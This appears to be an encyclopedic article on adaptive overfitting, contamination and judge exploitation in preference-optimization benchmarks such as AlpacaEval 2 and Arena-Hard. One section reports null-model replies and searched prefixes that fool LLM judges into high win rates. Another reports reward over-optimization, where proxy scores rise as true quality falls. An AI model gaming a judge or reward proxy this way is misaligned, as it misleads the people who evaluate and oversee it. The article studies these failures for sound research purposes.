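# Adaptive overfitting to held-out sets in preference optimization research

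## Preference optimization, its benchmarks and held-out data

Adaptive overfitting to held-out sets occurs when researchers score many versions of a system on a shared test set and keep the version that scores best. That version's lead comes partly from luck with those particular test items. The luck does not carry over to new items, so the published score overstates how well the system performs, even if no model trained on the test items.

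Adaptive overfitting may affect preference optimization, a family of methods that train a language model on pairs of responses, one marked as preferred. Developers use these methods to make chat assistants more helpful and less harmful. Academic groups regularly propose new methods and rank them on a few small public benchmarks, usually with another language model as the judge.

### Preference pairs and the DPO loss

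Preference optimization is a late stage in training a chat model. The model first learns to predict text from a very large corpus, then learns to follow instructions by imitating good answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Preference optimization then trains it on preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$. Either people or another model can label which response is preferred. In one common recipe, used in some of the experiments in *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024), the model being trained first generates five responses to each prompt, a ranking model scores them, and the best and worst become the pair.

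Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older way to use such data, fits a separate reward model to the comparisons and then trains the language model to earn high reward, with a penalty for drifting from its starting point. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed how to optimize the same objective without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Its method, DPO, is now the usual baseline.

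The derivation starts from the Bradley–Terry model, which sets the probability that people prefer $y_w$ to $y_l$ at $\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$. Here $r$ is an unobserved reward and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. For a given reward, the language model that best balances reward against drift has a known form: it multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales. Solving that expression for $r$ gives $\beta$ times the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Both responses in a pair share a prompt, so the extra term cancels. What remains is a loss that involves only language-model probabilities:

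$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta_w - \Delta_l)\big)\big], \qquad \Delta_i = \log \pi_\theta(y_i\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid x)
$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model being trained, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the frozen reference model (normally the SFT model), and the average is over the preference pairs. The log-ratios $\Delta_w$ and $\Delta_l$ are the changes in the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses since training began. Both start at zero, where the loss is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. If training raises the log-probability of the preferred response by 5 and lowers that of the rejected one by 5, then with $\beta = 0.1$ the quantity $\beta\,(\Delta_w - \Delta_l)$ is 1 and the loss falls to about 0.31. Pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order have the most influence on each update.

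The DPO loss depends on the gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses, so it can fall while the preferred response becomes less probable. Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) analyze this side effect in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* and change the optimizer to reduce it.

The result depends heavily on two numbers that the researcher must choose. The first, $\beta$, controls how far the model may move from the reference. When $\beta$ is large, a small change in probabilities is enough to make the loss small, so the model stays close to where it began. The second, the learning rate, sets the size of each update to the model's parameters. A rate that is too low leaves the model nearly unchanged, while one that is too high can damage what it already does well. Neither number has a single best value.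 Meng and colleagues found that a smaller $\beta$ could help a model built on Mistral-7B, but a large one worked better for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They also found that the best learning rate differed between methods and greatly influenced benchmark results. For DPO alone, they searched over three values of $\beta$ and four learning rates, which allow twelve combinations.

DPO has many successors, which Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, sort by the part of the recipe they alter: the data, the learning framework, the constraint on drift, or properties of the resulting model. Four variants recur in the comparisons:

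- IPO replaces the logistic loss with a squared one, which pulls the gap between the two log-ratios toward a fixed target instead of rewarding ever larger gaps.
- KTO does without pairs and scores each response separately as desirable or undesirable, relative to a reference point that reflects the model's overall drift.
- ORPO drops the reference model and adds to the ordinary fine-tuning loss a term that compares the odds of the preferred and rejected responses.
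- SimPO also drops the reference model, uses the average log-probability per token as the reward, and asks the preferred response to win by a margin $\gamma$.

### Three shared benchmarks

None of these losses directly measures whether a model gives better answers. Open-ended requests have no single correct reply for a program to check, and human ratings are slow and expensive, so most papers rely on an LLM judge, a language model that picks the better of two responses or scores a single one. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) found in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. LLM judges also have biases, such as a tendency to favor long answers.

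Three benchmarks that use such judges dominate the field. The main result in two of them is a win rate, the share of prompts on which the judge prefers a model's response to a fixed baseline model's.

| | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard v0.1 | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 805 | 500 | 80 questions of two turns |
| Baseline model | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 (0314 version) | None |
| Usual judge | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 or GPT-4 Turbo |
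| Form of judgment | Probability that the model's response is better | Five-point preference, in both orders | Grade from 1 to 10 |
| Reported result | Raw and length-controlled win rate | Win rate | Average grade |

AlpacaEval 2 uses 805 instructions from five datasets, chosen to represent what users asked Alpaca, an early public chatbot. The judge sees two responses in random order and returns the probability that the evaluated model's response is better. The raw win rate is the average of these probabilities, and longer answers inflate it. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate against its own standard answers was 22.9% when it was told to be concise and 64.3% when it was told to be detailed. They correct for this with a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preference from the model's identity, the difference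 in length and the instruction's difficulty. Setting the length term to zero gives the length-controlled win rate, which estimates what the win rate would be if both responses were equally long. With this correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rates under the same two prompts were much closer, at 41.9% and 51.6%.

Arena-Hard is a set of 500 difficult, mostly technical prompts, introduced in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024). Li, Chiang and colleagues started with 200,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply. They grouped the prompts into about 4,000 topics, had GPT-4 Turbo rate each prompt for qualities such as specificity and the need for domain knowledge, and kept two prompts from each of 250 high-scoring topics. The judge compares every pair of responses twice, with the order swapped, which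 produces 1,000 judgments per model. A statistical model then converts these judgments into a win rate.

MT-Bench is the smallest and oldest of the three. Zheng and colleagues wrote ten questions in each of eight categories, including writing, reasoning, mathematics and coding. Every question has a follow-up, such as a request to rewrite the previous answer under a new constraint. The judge usually grades each answer on its own rather than comparing it with another.

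The benchmarks differ considerably in how well they distinguish models. Li and colleagues took twenty well-known models and counted the pairs whose 95% confidence intervals did not overlap. Arena-Hard separated 87.4% of pairs and length-controlled AlpacaEval 83.2%, but MT-Bench only 22.6%. Distinguishing models is harder in preference optimization research, which compares versions of one underlying model. Meng and colleagues compared Llama-3-8B-Instruct with nine versions of it, each trained with a different method. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 Turbo as judge, all ten scored between 6.7 and 7.0. Their length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 ranged from 26.0% to 44.7%.

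All three benchmarks date from 2023 and 2024 and remain in regular use. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025) evaluated a new method on all of them in *Alignment Through Meta-Weighted Online Sampling*. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) used AlpacaEval 2 for their main experiments in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, citing earlier practice. *Rewarding Better Thinking for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) reports AlpacaEval 2 win rates with DPO as a baseline. *Uniform Information Density-Based Preference Optimization* (October 2026) uses all three benchmarks, and uses the shared set-up to compare its method indirectly with every method in the SimPO experiments.

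Papers may report results under the same benchmark name but change the judge or the baseline. *Uniform Information Density-Based Preference Optimization* substitutes Llama-3.3 70B for the usual judge. *Less Data, Better Alignment* (2026) keeps the number of instructions at 805 but compares responses with those of a much older model, text-davinci-003. Such substitutions can change results greatly. *LSC-DPO* (2026) scored the Llama-3-8B models that Meng and colleagues had trained from an SFT model and released, using Arena-Hard v0.1 with the newer gpt-4.1 as judge. Every preference-optimized model scored below the SFT model. In the original results, the SFT model had won 3.3% of comparisons, the DPO model 15.9% and the SimPO model 23.4%. A win rate therefore depends on the prompts, the baseline and the judge as well as the model, and two papers' figures are comparable only if the first three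 are the same.

### Held-out data and the error of a score

Machine learning traditionally divides data into three parts. The algorithm learns from the training set. Researchers use the validation set to choose between configurations. A configuration is one full setting of a training run: the method, its hyperparameters (such as $\beta$ and the learning rate), the saved checkpoint and the random seed. Researchers then use the test set to estimate how well the chosen configuration performs. Validation and test sets are both held-out sets, since neither is used in training, and they differ only in how researchers use the scores. If test scores help researchers decide which configuration to report, the test set has become a validation set.

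Preference optimization does not fit this scheme well. Researchers can easily hold out some preference pairs and check whether the trained model ranks them correctly, but ranking them correctly does not guarantee better responses. When Meng and colleagues increased SimPO's margin $\gamma$, accuracy on held-out pairs kept improving, but the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose and then fell. A validation set that tracks win rates needs separate prompts, newly generated responses and more calls to a judge. The public benchmarks do not include such a set, and researchers often tune on the benchmark scores instead.

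Even a test set that nobody has used for tuning gives an imprecise answer. Its prompts are a sample from a larger population, namely all the prompts that the same source could have supplied, and another sample would give a somewhat different win rate. The standard error measures the typical size of that difference. If the judge records a plain win or loss on each of $n$ independent prompts, and the true win rate is $p$, then

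$$
\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}
$$

The standard error of a 30% win rate on the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2 is $\sqrt{0.3 \times 0.7 / 805} \approx 0.016$, or 1.6 percentage points. For the same win rate on Arena-Hard's 500 prompts, it is about 2.0 points. A 95% confidence interval extends roughly two standard errors each way, or about ±3.2 points on AlpacaEval 2 and ±4.0 on Arena-Hard. Halving the standard error takes four times as many prompts.

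Published errors are smaller. Meng and colleagues report errors of 1.3 to 1.4 points for models with raw win rates near 30% on AlpacaEval 2. These errors are smaller because the judge gives probabilities instead of plain wins and losses. A verdict of 0.6 is closer to the average than a verdict of 1, so the results vary less from prompt to prompt.

On Arena-Hard, the same paper reports 95% intervals of only about ±2 points around a 30% win rate, half the width the simple formula suggests. Graded preferences explain some of the difference. Another likely reason is that Li and colleagues compute the interval by resampling the comparisons, two for each prompt. Both comparisons use the same pair of responses, so they carry less information than judgments on two separate prompts. Treating them as independent makes the interval too narrow as a guide to the win rate on 500 new prompts.

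Some papers instead report how much their results depend on chance in training. *Less Data, Better Alignment*, for example, gives the mean and spread over four random seeds. All four runs are tested on the same instructions, however, so the spread is little guide to how the result would change on new ones.

Published gains vary in size relative to these errors. In the Mistral-7B base setting of Meng and colleagues, SimPO's raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2 is 20.8% and DPO's is 12.5%. If the two scores are treated as independent, this lead of 8.3 points is more than five times its standard error of about 1.6. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the win rates are 40.5% and 37.9%, and the lead of 2.6 points is only 1.3 times its standard error, so it could be due to chance. Both methods answered the same prompts, so comparing them prompt by prompt could be more precise.

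This arithmetic assumes that researchers chose the configuration before they saw its score. Suppose instead that a team trains several dozen configurations, scores each on the same 805 prompts and publishes the best. The formula still describes the error of any one configuration picked in advance, but the team picked the winner by its score, which favors configurations that happen to suit those prompts. Some of the winner's gain over the baseline may therefore disappear on fresh prompts from the same source, scored by the same judge.

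## What adaptive overfitting is, and what else inflates scores

A few symbols make the drop on fresh prompts precise. Let $S$ be a benchmark's $n$ prompts, treated as a random sample from a source $D$. For a configuration $c$, let $J(c,x)$ be the judge's verdict on its response to prompt $x$, from 0 for a loss to 1 for a win. The configuration then has a win rate on the benchmark and an expected win rate on fresh prompts:

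$$
W_S^J(c) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x \in S} J(c,x), \qquad W_D^J(c) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,[J(c,x)]
$$

If $\hat{c}$ is the configuration that the researchers chose to report, and no test item entered its training data, the adaptivity gap is

$$
W_S^J(\hat{c}) - W_D^J(\hat{c})
$$

This difference, averaged over all the samples the source could have supplied, is zero for a configuration fixed in advance and positive for one chosen by its benchmark score. Any single measured gap also includes sampling error, so a 1-point gap on AlpacaEval 2, where the standard error is about 1.6 points, is weak evidence of adaptive overfitting.

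The term comes from *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), in which Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for two image-classification benchmarks. They measured errors instead of wins, so overfitting makes the difference negative in their version.

### Four parts of an inflated score

Readers of a paper usually care about something further away than $W_D^J$: how often people would prefer the model's responses on the prompts that matter to them. Write $H$ for people's verdicts and $D'$ for the source of those prompts. Write $\tilde{W}_S^J$ for the benchmark score the model would have earned without training on any test items. The distance between the reported score and real quality then splits into four parts:

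$$
W_S^J - W_{D'}^H = \underbrace{(W_S^J - \tilde{W}_S^J)}_{\text{contamination}} + \underbrace{(\tilde{W}_S^J - W_D^J)}_{\text{adaptivity gap}} + \underbrace{(W_D^J - W_D^H)}_{\text{judge exploitation}} + \underbrace{(W_D^H - W_{D'}^H)}_{\text{distribution shift}}
$$

Each part has an experiment that changes one thing and holds the rest fixed.

| Part | What changes | Experiment that isolates it |
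|---|---|---|
| Contamination | Whether the model trained on test items | A test for memorized items, then rescoring without credit for them |
| Adaptivity gap | Old prompts to fresh ones from the same source | Fresh prompts, same judge |
| Judge exploitation | The judge model to people | Human raters, or another judge, on the same responses |
| Distribution shift | The source of the prompts | Prompts from a new source, same raters |

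Suppose a paper reports a win rate of 40%. The rate falls to 39% without memorized items, to 36% on fresh prompts, to 30% with human raters, and to 28% with human raters on prompts from another source. In this invented example, the reported rate is 12 points too high, and adaptive overfitting accounts for 3 of those points, the drop from 39% to 36%.

Any of the parts can be negative. For example, new prompts may be easier than old ones. A judge may also score every model, trained or not, higher than people do, which is miscalibration. Exploitation is the amount by which training or tuning widens the difference between the judge's scores and people's, so the experiment should measure that difference before and after.

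Human raters are imperfect too. Lambert's *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation* describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that made the model agree with almost anything. Offline benchmarks looked good and users in A/B tests preferred the update, but OpenAI soon withdrew it.

Liang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat On Evaluation?*, compare a model's scores on public benchmarks with its scores on private tests that a program builds from recent scientific preprints. They divide the difference by the average of the two scores and treat the result as a measure of contamination. But on the private tests, models reorder shuffled sentences, fill gaps and pick the next passage, while most public benchmarks use other tasks. A model may score lower on the private tests simply because their tasks are harder, and the comparison cannot separate this effect from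 contamination.

### Null models and long answers

Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) give an extreme example of a judge's scores departing from quality in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*. They submitted "null models" that return the same text for every instruction. People would never prefer such replies, so the models' entire win rate is inflation.

Replies that merely praised themselves won less than 1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2. A hand-made reply that imitated the layout of the judge's instructions caused GPT-4 Turbo to misidentify the text it was meant to assess, and reached a length-controlled win rate of 76.8%. Adding a prefix, found by trying random changes and keeping those that the judge favored, raised that rate to 86.5%. Similar replies scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench.

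The prefix search for AlpacaEval 2 used ten instructions from a public training set and none from the benchmark, so the prefix raises the score by exploiting the judge. The team compared candidate replies on some benchmark instructions, so selection may account for a little of the hand-made part's effect, but luck with particular prompts cannot explain a jump from under 1% to 76.8%.

A further experiment comes close to measuring how closely a prefix fits the test prompts themselves. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct as judge, a prefix found by searching on other instructions had a raw win rate of 86.3%, and one found by searching on the test instructions had 99.4%. At least 86 points therefore transferred between sets of prompts. The remaining 13 are probably an upper limit on adaptive overfitting, because the two searches drew on different sources and part of the difference may come from using the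 right kind of instruction rather than the exact test prompts. The paper reports using eight instructions in its Llama-3 searches. If the search on test instructions also used eight, nearly all of the 805 scored prompts were new to it, and the adaptivity gap was much smaller than 13 points.

A more ordinary case is a model tuned to write longer answers for a judge that favors them. Its win rate rises equally on the benchmark and on fresh prompts, so its adaptivity gap is zero. The model is exploiting the judge, unless the extra material helps readers. People also tend to choose the longer answer. In AlpacaEval's annotation data, which Zheng, Pang and colleagues reproduce, human raters preferred the longer of two responses 64% of the time and GPT-4 did so 68% of the time. Only the part of the gain that people would not endorse is inflation.

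One tuning run can produce both effects. If researchers try ten target lengths and report the best one, say 412 words, the general advantage of long answers will carry over to fresh prompts, but any advantage of 412 words over 390 may be luck.

### Length control as a partial remedy

Length-controlled win rates address one known form of judge exploitation. Dubois and colleagues found that the correction raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote, from 0.94 to 0.98. On the corrected leaderboard, a June 2023 version of GPT-4, which wrote short answers, rose 20 places, while a Mistral model trained with DPO fell eight as its win rate dropped from 34.9% to 30.0%. Preference-trained open models lost the most places, which is consistent with the suspicion that their developers had benefited from the judge's bias toward long answers.

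Length-controlled win rates still depend partly on response length. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), a single Llama-3-8B model's length-controlled win rate ranged from 23% to 29% depending on the response length specified in its instructions, a difference as large as many published gains.

The regression can also raise a model's score for the wrong reason. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters except where they were already good and about as long as the baseline's. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but the regression attributed the losses to the answers' brevity and predicted 25.9% at equal length. A penalty on the length term reduced this to 12.2%. Null models also benefited from short replies. Their best raw win rate was 76.9%, ten points below the length-controlled figure.

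Length control does not correct for other biases unless someone adds them to the regression, and it does not prevent adaptive overfitting. A team can select the configuration with the luckiest score out of fifty as easily by length-controlled win rate as by raw win rate.

### Style and substance

Formatting and tone may affect judges' scores more than length does. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2025) asked judges on Arena-Hard to rate responses overall and on five criteria. Across models, and averaged over four judges, the overall score correlated at 0.999 with style, 0.88 with correctness and 0.11 with conciseness. Each judge gave both the overall and the style scores, so a good general impression of a response may have influenced its style score.

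Their second experiment avoids that problem by altering the responses of one strong model. Changing an important fact in each response lowered the model's score by 13%. Rewriting the responses in a sarcastic tone, with the facts intact, lowered it by 96%.

They also compared models before and after DPO on Arena-Hard and on 19 benchmarks with known right answers. The table gives the change in points for three SFT datasets.

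| SFT data | Arena-Hard | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-SFT-Mix | +8.1 | −1.0 | +0.7 | +0.4 |
| Magpie | +22.8 | −1.8 | +1.9 | +5.0 |
| UltraChat | +4.6 | −1.8 | −2.0 | +0.6 |

The changes in instruction following are within the margin of error, but most of the losses in knowledge are larger than chance would produce. Some of the Arena-Hard gain may still be real, because a well-organized answer helps the reader in a way that a multiple-choice knowledge test cannot measure. Human votes on Chatbot Arena also correlate only moderately with such tests. The comparison shows that a judge's win rate is poor evidence for the claims about accuracy or safety that papers on preference optimization often make.

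Newer judges differ in how strongly they favor formatting. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) showed five judges pairs of responses with identical content, one in markdown (headings, bullet points and bold type) and one in plain prose. Four judges chose markdown much more often. On a subsample of 30 pairs, those four chose it 73% to 97% of the time, while two human annotators averaged 57%. The fifth judge, GPT-4o, was close to the human average at 53%. The human figure is rough because there were so few pairs and annotators, but comparing judges with people on identical content is the right kind of experiment for separating exploitation of a judge's bias from a real advantage of formatting.

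The evidence is mixed on whether judges favor longer answers. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) ran 21 judges on MT-Bench's response pairs and found almost no correlation between the difference in length and the verdict, below 0.011 for every judge. Soumik padded answers to nearly three times their length and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B, which were also in the first study, strongly favored the padded version, while Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favored the short one. Answers in ordinary pairs differ in much besides length, which can hide a preference that padding reveals. Padding is also closer to what a model may learn to do when its training rewards length.

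Norman and colleagues also give a lower estimate of how well judges match people. GPT-4o agreed with human labels on 83% of MT-Bench pairs where the human had a preference, but Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.45. Differences can be larger in creative work. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), people and an LLM judge compared stories from reasoning models with those from other models. The judge favored the reasoning models at a rate above the human 95% interval in 17 of 18 comparisons.

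### Reward over-optimization

Over-optimization is a well-known failure in preference training that resembles overfitting. Researchers optimize a model against a proxy for human preference, such as a reward model, and past some point the proxy score keeps rising while real quality falls. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model does worse on held-out data. An over-optimized model's proxy score still improves on held-out prompts, but it no longer tracks the goal. In the decomposition above, over-optimization belongs with judge exploitation, and testing on fresh prompts alone will not detect it.

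Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect by letting a large "gold" reward model stand in for people. It labeled 100,000 comparisons, from which they trained smaller proxy models. They then optimized against a proxy and scored the results with both. In one method, best-of-$n$ sampling, the language model writes $n$ responses and the proxy picks one. If $d$ is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the optimized model has moved from its starting point, the gold reward followed

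$$
R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)
$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants, unrelated to the $\beta$ of DPO. The curve rises at first, peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Larger proxies and more preference data gave better gold scores.

Part of this has the same arithmetic as adaptive overfitting. Suppose the proxy score is the true reward $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, both normal with mean zero. A candidate with proxy score $\hat{x}$ then has an expected true reward of

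$$
\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat{X} = \hat{x}] = \hat{x}\,\frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X)+\operatorname{Var}(Z)}
$$

If noise and true reward have equal variance, half of any apparent advantage is noise. In adaptive overfitting, $Z$ is chance error from the sample of prompts, so it changes when the prompts change. In over-optimization, $Z$ is an error in the reward model, which stays the same on new prompts. This simple model predicts that the true gain will be smaller than the apparent gain, but never that true reward will fall. The fall that Gao and colleagues observed therefore needs a further cause, such as noise with a different distribution or responses unlike any in the proxy's training data.

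Some of the proxy's error comes from limited preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on the true gain that grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of preference comparisons and $K$ the permitted KL divergence. Their experiments, with up to 300,000 comparisons labeled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model, fit this form closely. When data are the bottleneck, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the attainable gain by only about a quarter. Raising $K$ without adding data then leaves the limit unchanged and risks over-optimization. However, this limit comes from the training data, so a researcher could reach it without ever looking at a benchmark.

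DPO and its relatives have no separate reward model but show the same pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits a similar curve to their win rates as divergence grows, and finds that a length penalty does not solve the problem. The paper uses GPT-4's verdicts as its measure of true quality. On AlpacaEval 2, researchers tune against a GPT-4 model's verdicts as a proxy, so a method can look free of over-optimization to the judge and still depart from what people want.

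### Contamination

Adaptive overfitting occurs when the test set influences the choice of model only through the scores models get on it. This differs from contamination, where the test items themselves get into the training data and the model may be able to recite them.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) gives unusually direct evidence of benchmark leakage. The study gave four public base models (models before any chat training) a few solved examples and a test question from each of 20 benchmarks, then let them continue writing past the answer. Some produced other test questions and answers that were not in the input. The study counted an item as leaked only if the complete question and reference answer matched. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and in one case copied a typing error from the original. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced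 9%.

The study then rescored each model with every leaked item marked wrong. ERNIE's average fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and DeepSeek's from 78.0 to 76.5. This overcorrects, since a model might have solved some of the leaked items unaided. But the strict matching rule undercorrects, because a model can benefit from an item without reciting it word for word.

A test that checks whether a model can recite benchmark items could not detect adaptive overfitting, which happens without the model memorizing any. The leaked benchmarks have fixed answers, whereas AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard consist of open-ended requests, so memorizing their prompts does not give a model a correct answer to repeat. Contamination could still raise scores on these two benchmarks if the training data included responses that had scored well on their prompts.

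### Inflated levels and wrong rankings

Two complaints about benchmarks often run together: that scores are too high, and that they put methods in the wrong order. Let $I(A)$ and $I(B)$ be the total inflation in the scores of methods $A$ and $B$. Then

$$
\text{reported difference} = \text{true difference} + I(A) - I(B)
$$

Inflation that raises two methods' scores equally doesn't change the difference between them. If the true win rates are 30% and 29% and each score is 5 points too high, both scores are wrong but the order is right. The order can be wrong only if one score is inflated more than the other. For example, if a new method's true win rate is 29% and its score is 4 points too high, while the baseline's is 30% and its score is only 1 point too high, the new method will appear to lead by 2 points even though it is worse.

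Recht and colleagues found that scores fell 11 to 14 points on their new ImageNet test set, but the models stayed in almost the same order. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, leaked test items changed the order. ERNIE ranked first of the four models on the original scores and last after correction for the leaked items, because it had memorized far more than the others.

Preference optimization papers usually compare methods on one starting model, so contamination in that model raises all their scores and should largely cancel out in the comparison. Judge exploitation cancels less well, since some methods lengthen or reformat answers more than others. The adaptivity gap cancels only if every method has had a similar chance to benefit from luck. If developers tune a new method over dozens of runs but leave the baseline at its default settings, the new method has had more chances to score well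 by luck.

Besides getting the level of a score or the ranking of methods wrong, an evaluation can get the size of a gain wrong. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) compared an LLM judge with a human rater on program code before and after a language model had tidied it. Both preferred the tidied version in at least 18 of 20 pairs, but the improvement the judge reported was 2.8 times as large as the human's. The exact ratio means little with one rater and 20 pairs, but the case shows why agreement on rankings, the usual evidence for trusting a judge, cannot validate a claim that one method beats another by 8 points. Lambert similarly observes that preference tuning reliably raises scores on AlpacaEval and MT-Bench without proportional gains on Chatbot Arena or in real use.

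## How benchmark scores guide tuning in preference optimization studies

A result is test-tuned if researchers chose its configuration using scores on the same test set they report results on. To judge whether a published win rate is test-tuned, a reader needs to know how many configurations the researchers tried and which data they used to choose among them. Two papers that describe their tuning in detail give the number of configurations but not the data used for selection.

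### From search grid to results table

Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-DPO*, propose training the same model twice. The first round tunes the SFT model with DPO or SimPO. The second round starts again from the original SFT model and trains it with DPO, using the tuned model as the reference. They tested this on four starting models and reported results on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard v0.1.

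Their search for good settings had two stages. They first held the learning rate at $6\times10^{-7}$ and tried seven values of $\beta$ for DPO and twelve combinations of $\beta$ and $\gamma$ for SimPO. They then took the two best settings and tried four other learning rates with each, which added eight runs. For each starting model, that makes 15 configurations of DPO and 20 of SimPO. (The main text describes carrying forward only the single best setting, which would give 11 and 16.) The second round of training had its own search. If that search reused the DPO grid, the results for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct came from 65 configurations:

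| Method | Configurations | Winning setting | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 15 | $\beta=0.05$, learning rate $6\times10^{-7}$ | 36.3% | 30.6% |
| SimPO | 20 | $\beta=2.5$, $\gamma=1.0$, learning rate $1\times10^{-6}$ | 33.8% | 28.1% |
| Pre-DPO, with the DPO model as reference | 15 more | $\beta=0.05$, learning rate $1\times10^{-6}$ | 39.3% | 34.7% |
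| Pre-DPO, with the SimPO model as reference | 15 more | $\beta=0.1$, learning rate $1\times10^{-6}$ | 35.0% | 30.0% |

The best DPO run used the first-stage learning rate, so it was one of the first seven runs, and none of the eight later runs beat it. The best Pre-DPO result came from trying 30 configurations, 15 to find its reference model and 15 to train against that model. The best DPO result came from half as many and scored 3.0 points lower on AlpacaEval 2.

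Pan and colleagues call the winning settings optimal without saying what measure they used to choose them. If they used the loss on held-out preference pairs, or a judge's verdicts on separate prompts, the reported win rates would have no adaptivity gap on average. They may instead have used the two benchmarks, which would make the results test-tuned.

Their search ranges came from Meng and colleagues, whose own larger search covered nine methods with four learning rates each. If Meng and colleagues combined every listed value with every learning rate, they tested 12 configurations for DPO, 48 for SimPO and 244 across all nine methods, for each of four starting models. They had also compared three batch sizes and three training lengths in preliminary runs.

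Meng and colleagues write that they tuned each baseline thoroughly and report its best performance. They don't specify, in either the set-up description or the tuning appendix, which data they used to identify the best result. They did plot AlpacaEval 2 win rates for a range of $\beta$ and $\gamma$ values and use benchmark scores to justify parts of the loss. For example, they reported that setting the margin $\gamma$ to zero lowered the length-controlled win rate of the Mistral-7B base model from 21.5% to 16.8%.

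They also tuned the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words. They tried five temperatures on the Llama-3 base model trained with DPO and used the best one for every method. Temperature doesn't affect the loss on held-out pairs, so they must have compared generated responses to some set of prompts, which the paper does not name. Because they chose the temperature using DPO, any luck in the choice would favor DPO.

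This evidence shows that the SimPO team scored more configurations on AlpacaEval 2 than appear in the main results table, so information about the test prompts was available while they developed the method. It does not prove that the SimPO results were tuned to the test set.

### Validation loss as a selection signal

Held-out preference pairs require the fewest resources of any validation set, because researchers can compute the DPO loss on them without generating new responses or using a judge. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) tested how well this loss works for choosing configurations.

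They used five sizes of Qwen3, an open model family, from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. After supervised fine-tuning, they trained each size with DPO under 10 to 18 combinations of learning rate and $\beta$, 70 in all, and held back 1,300 preference pairs for validation. They then scored every configuration on eleven benchmarks. Four were chat benchmarks with an LLM judge: AlpacaEval 2, MT-Bench, a newer version of Arena-Hard, and an Elo rating based on comparisons with other chat models. The other seven, which the paper calls static, need no judge and cover areas including school mathematics, science questions and compliance with formatting instructions.

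The choice of configuration affected scores more than the decision to use DPO. At 4 billion parameters, the best and worst configurations were about 295 Elo points apart, so the best would win an estimated 84.5% of comparisons with the worst. DPO gained 176 points over the SFT checkpoint it started from, equivalent to winning 73.3% of comparisons. The worst configurations scored below that checkpoint.

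To measure the cost of a bad choice, Mahadik and colleagues standardized each benchmark's scores and averaged them into a single score $Z_c$ for each configuration $c$. The normalized regret of choosing $c$ is

$$
\text{regret}(c) = \frac{\max_j Z_j - Z_c}{\max_j Z_j - \min_j Z_j}
$$

where $j$ runs over all the configurations in the comparison. Regret is 0 for the best configuration and 1 for the worst. Choosing the configuration with the lowest validation loss gave an average regret of 0.62 on the chat benchmarks, 0.50 on the static ones and 0.53 on all eleven. At the smallest size, it picked the worst configuration for chat.

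The full rankings did not agree much better. Spearman's rank correlation ranges from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones, with 0 meaning they are unrelated. Pooled across sizes, the correlation between low validation loss and high scores was 0.18 for chat benchmarks, 0.10 for static ones and 0.14 for all eleven.

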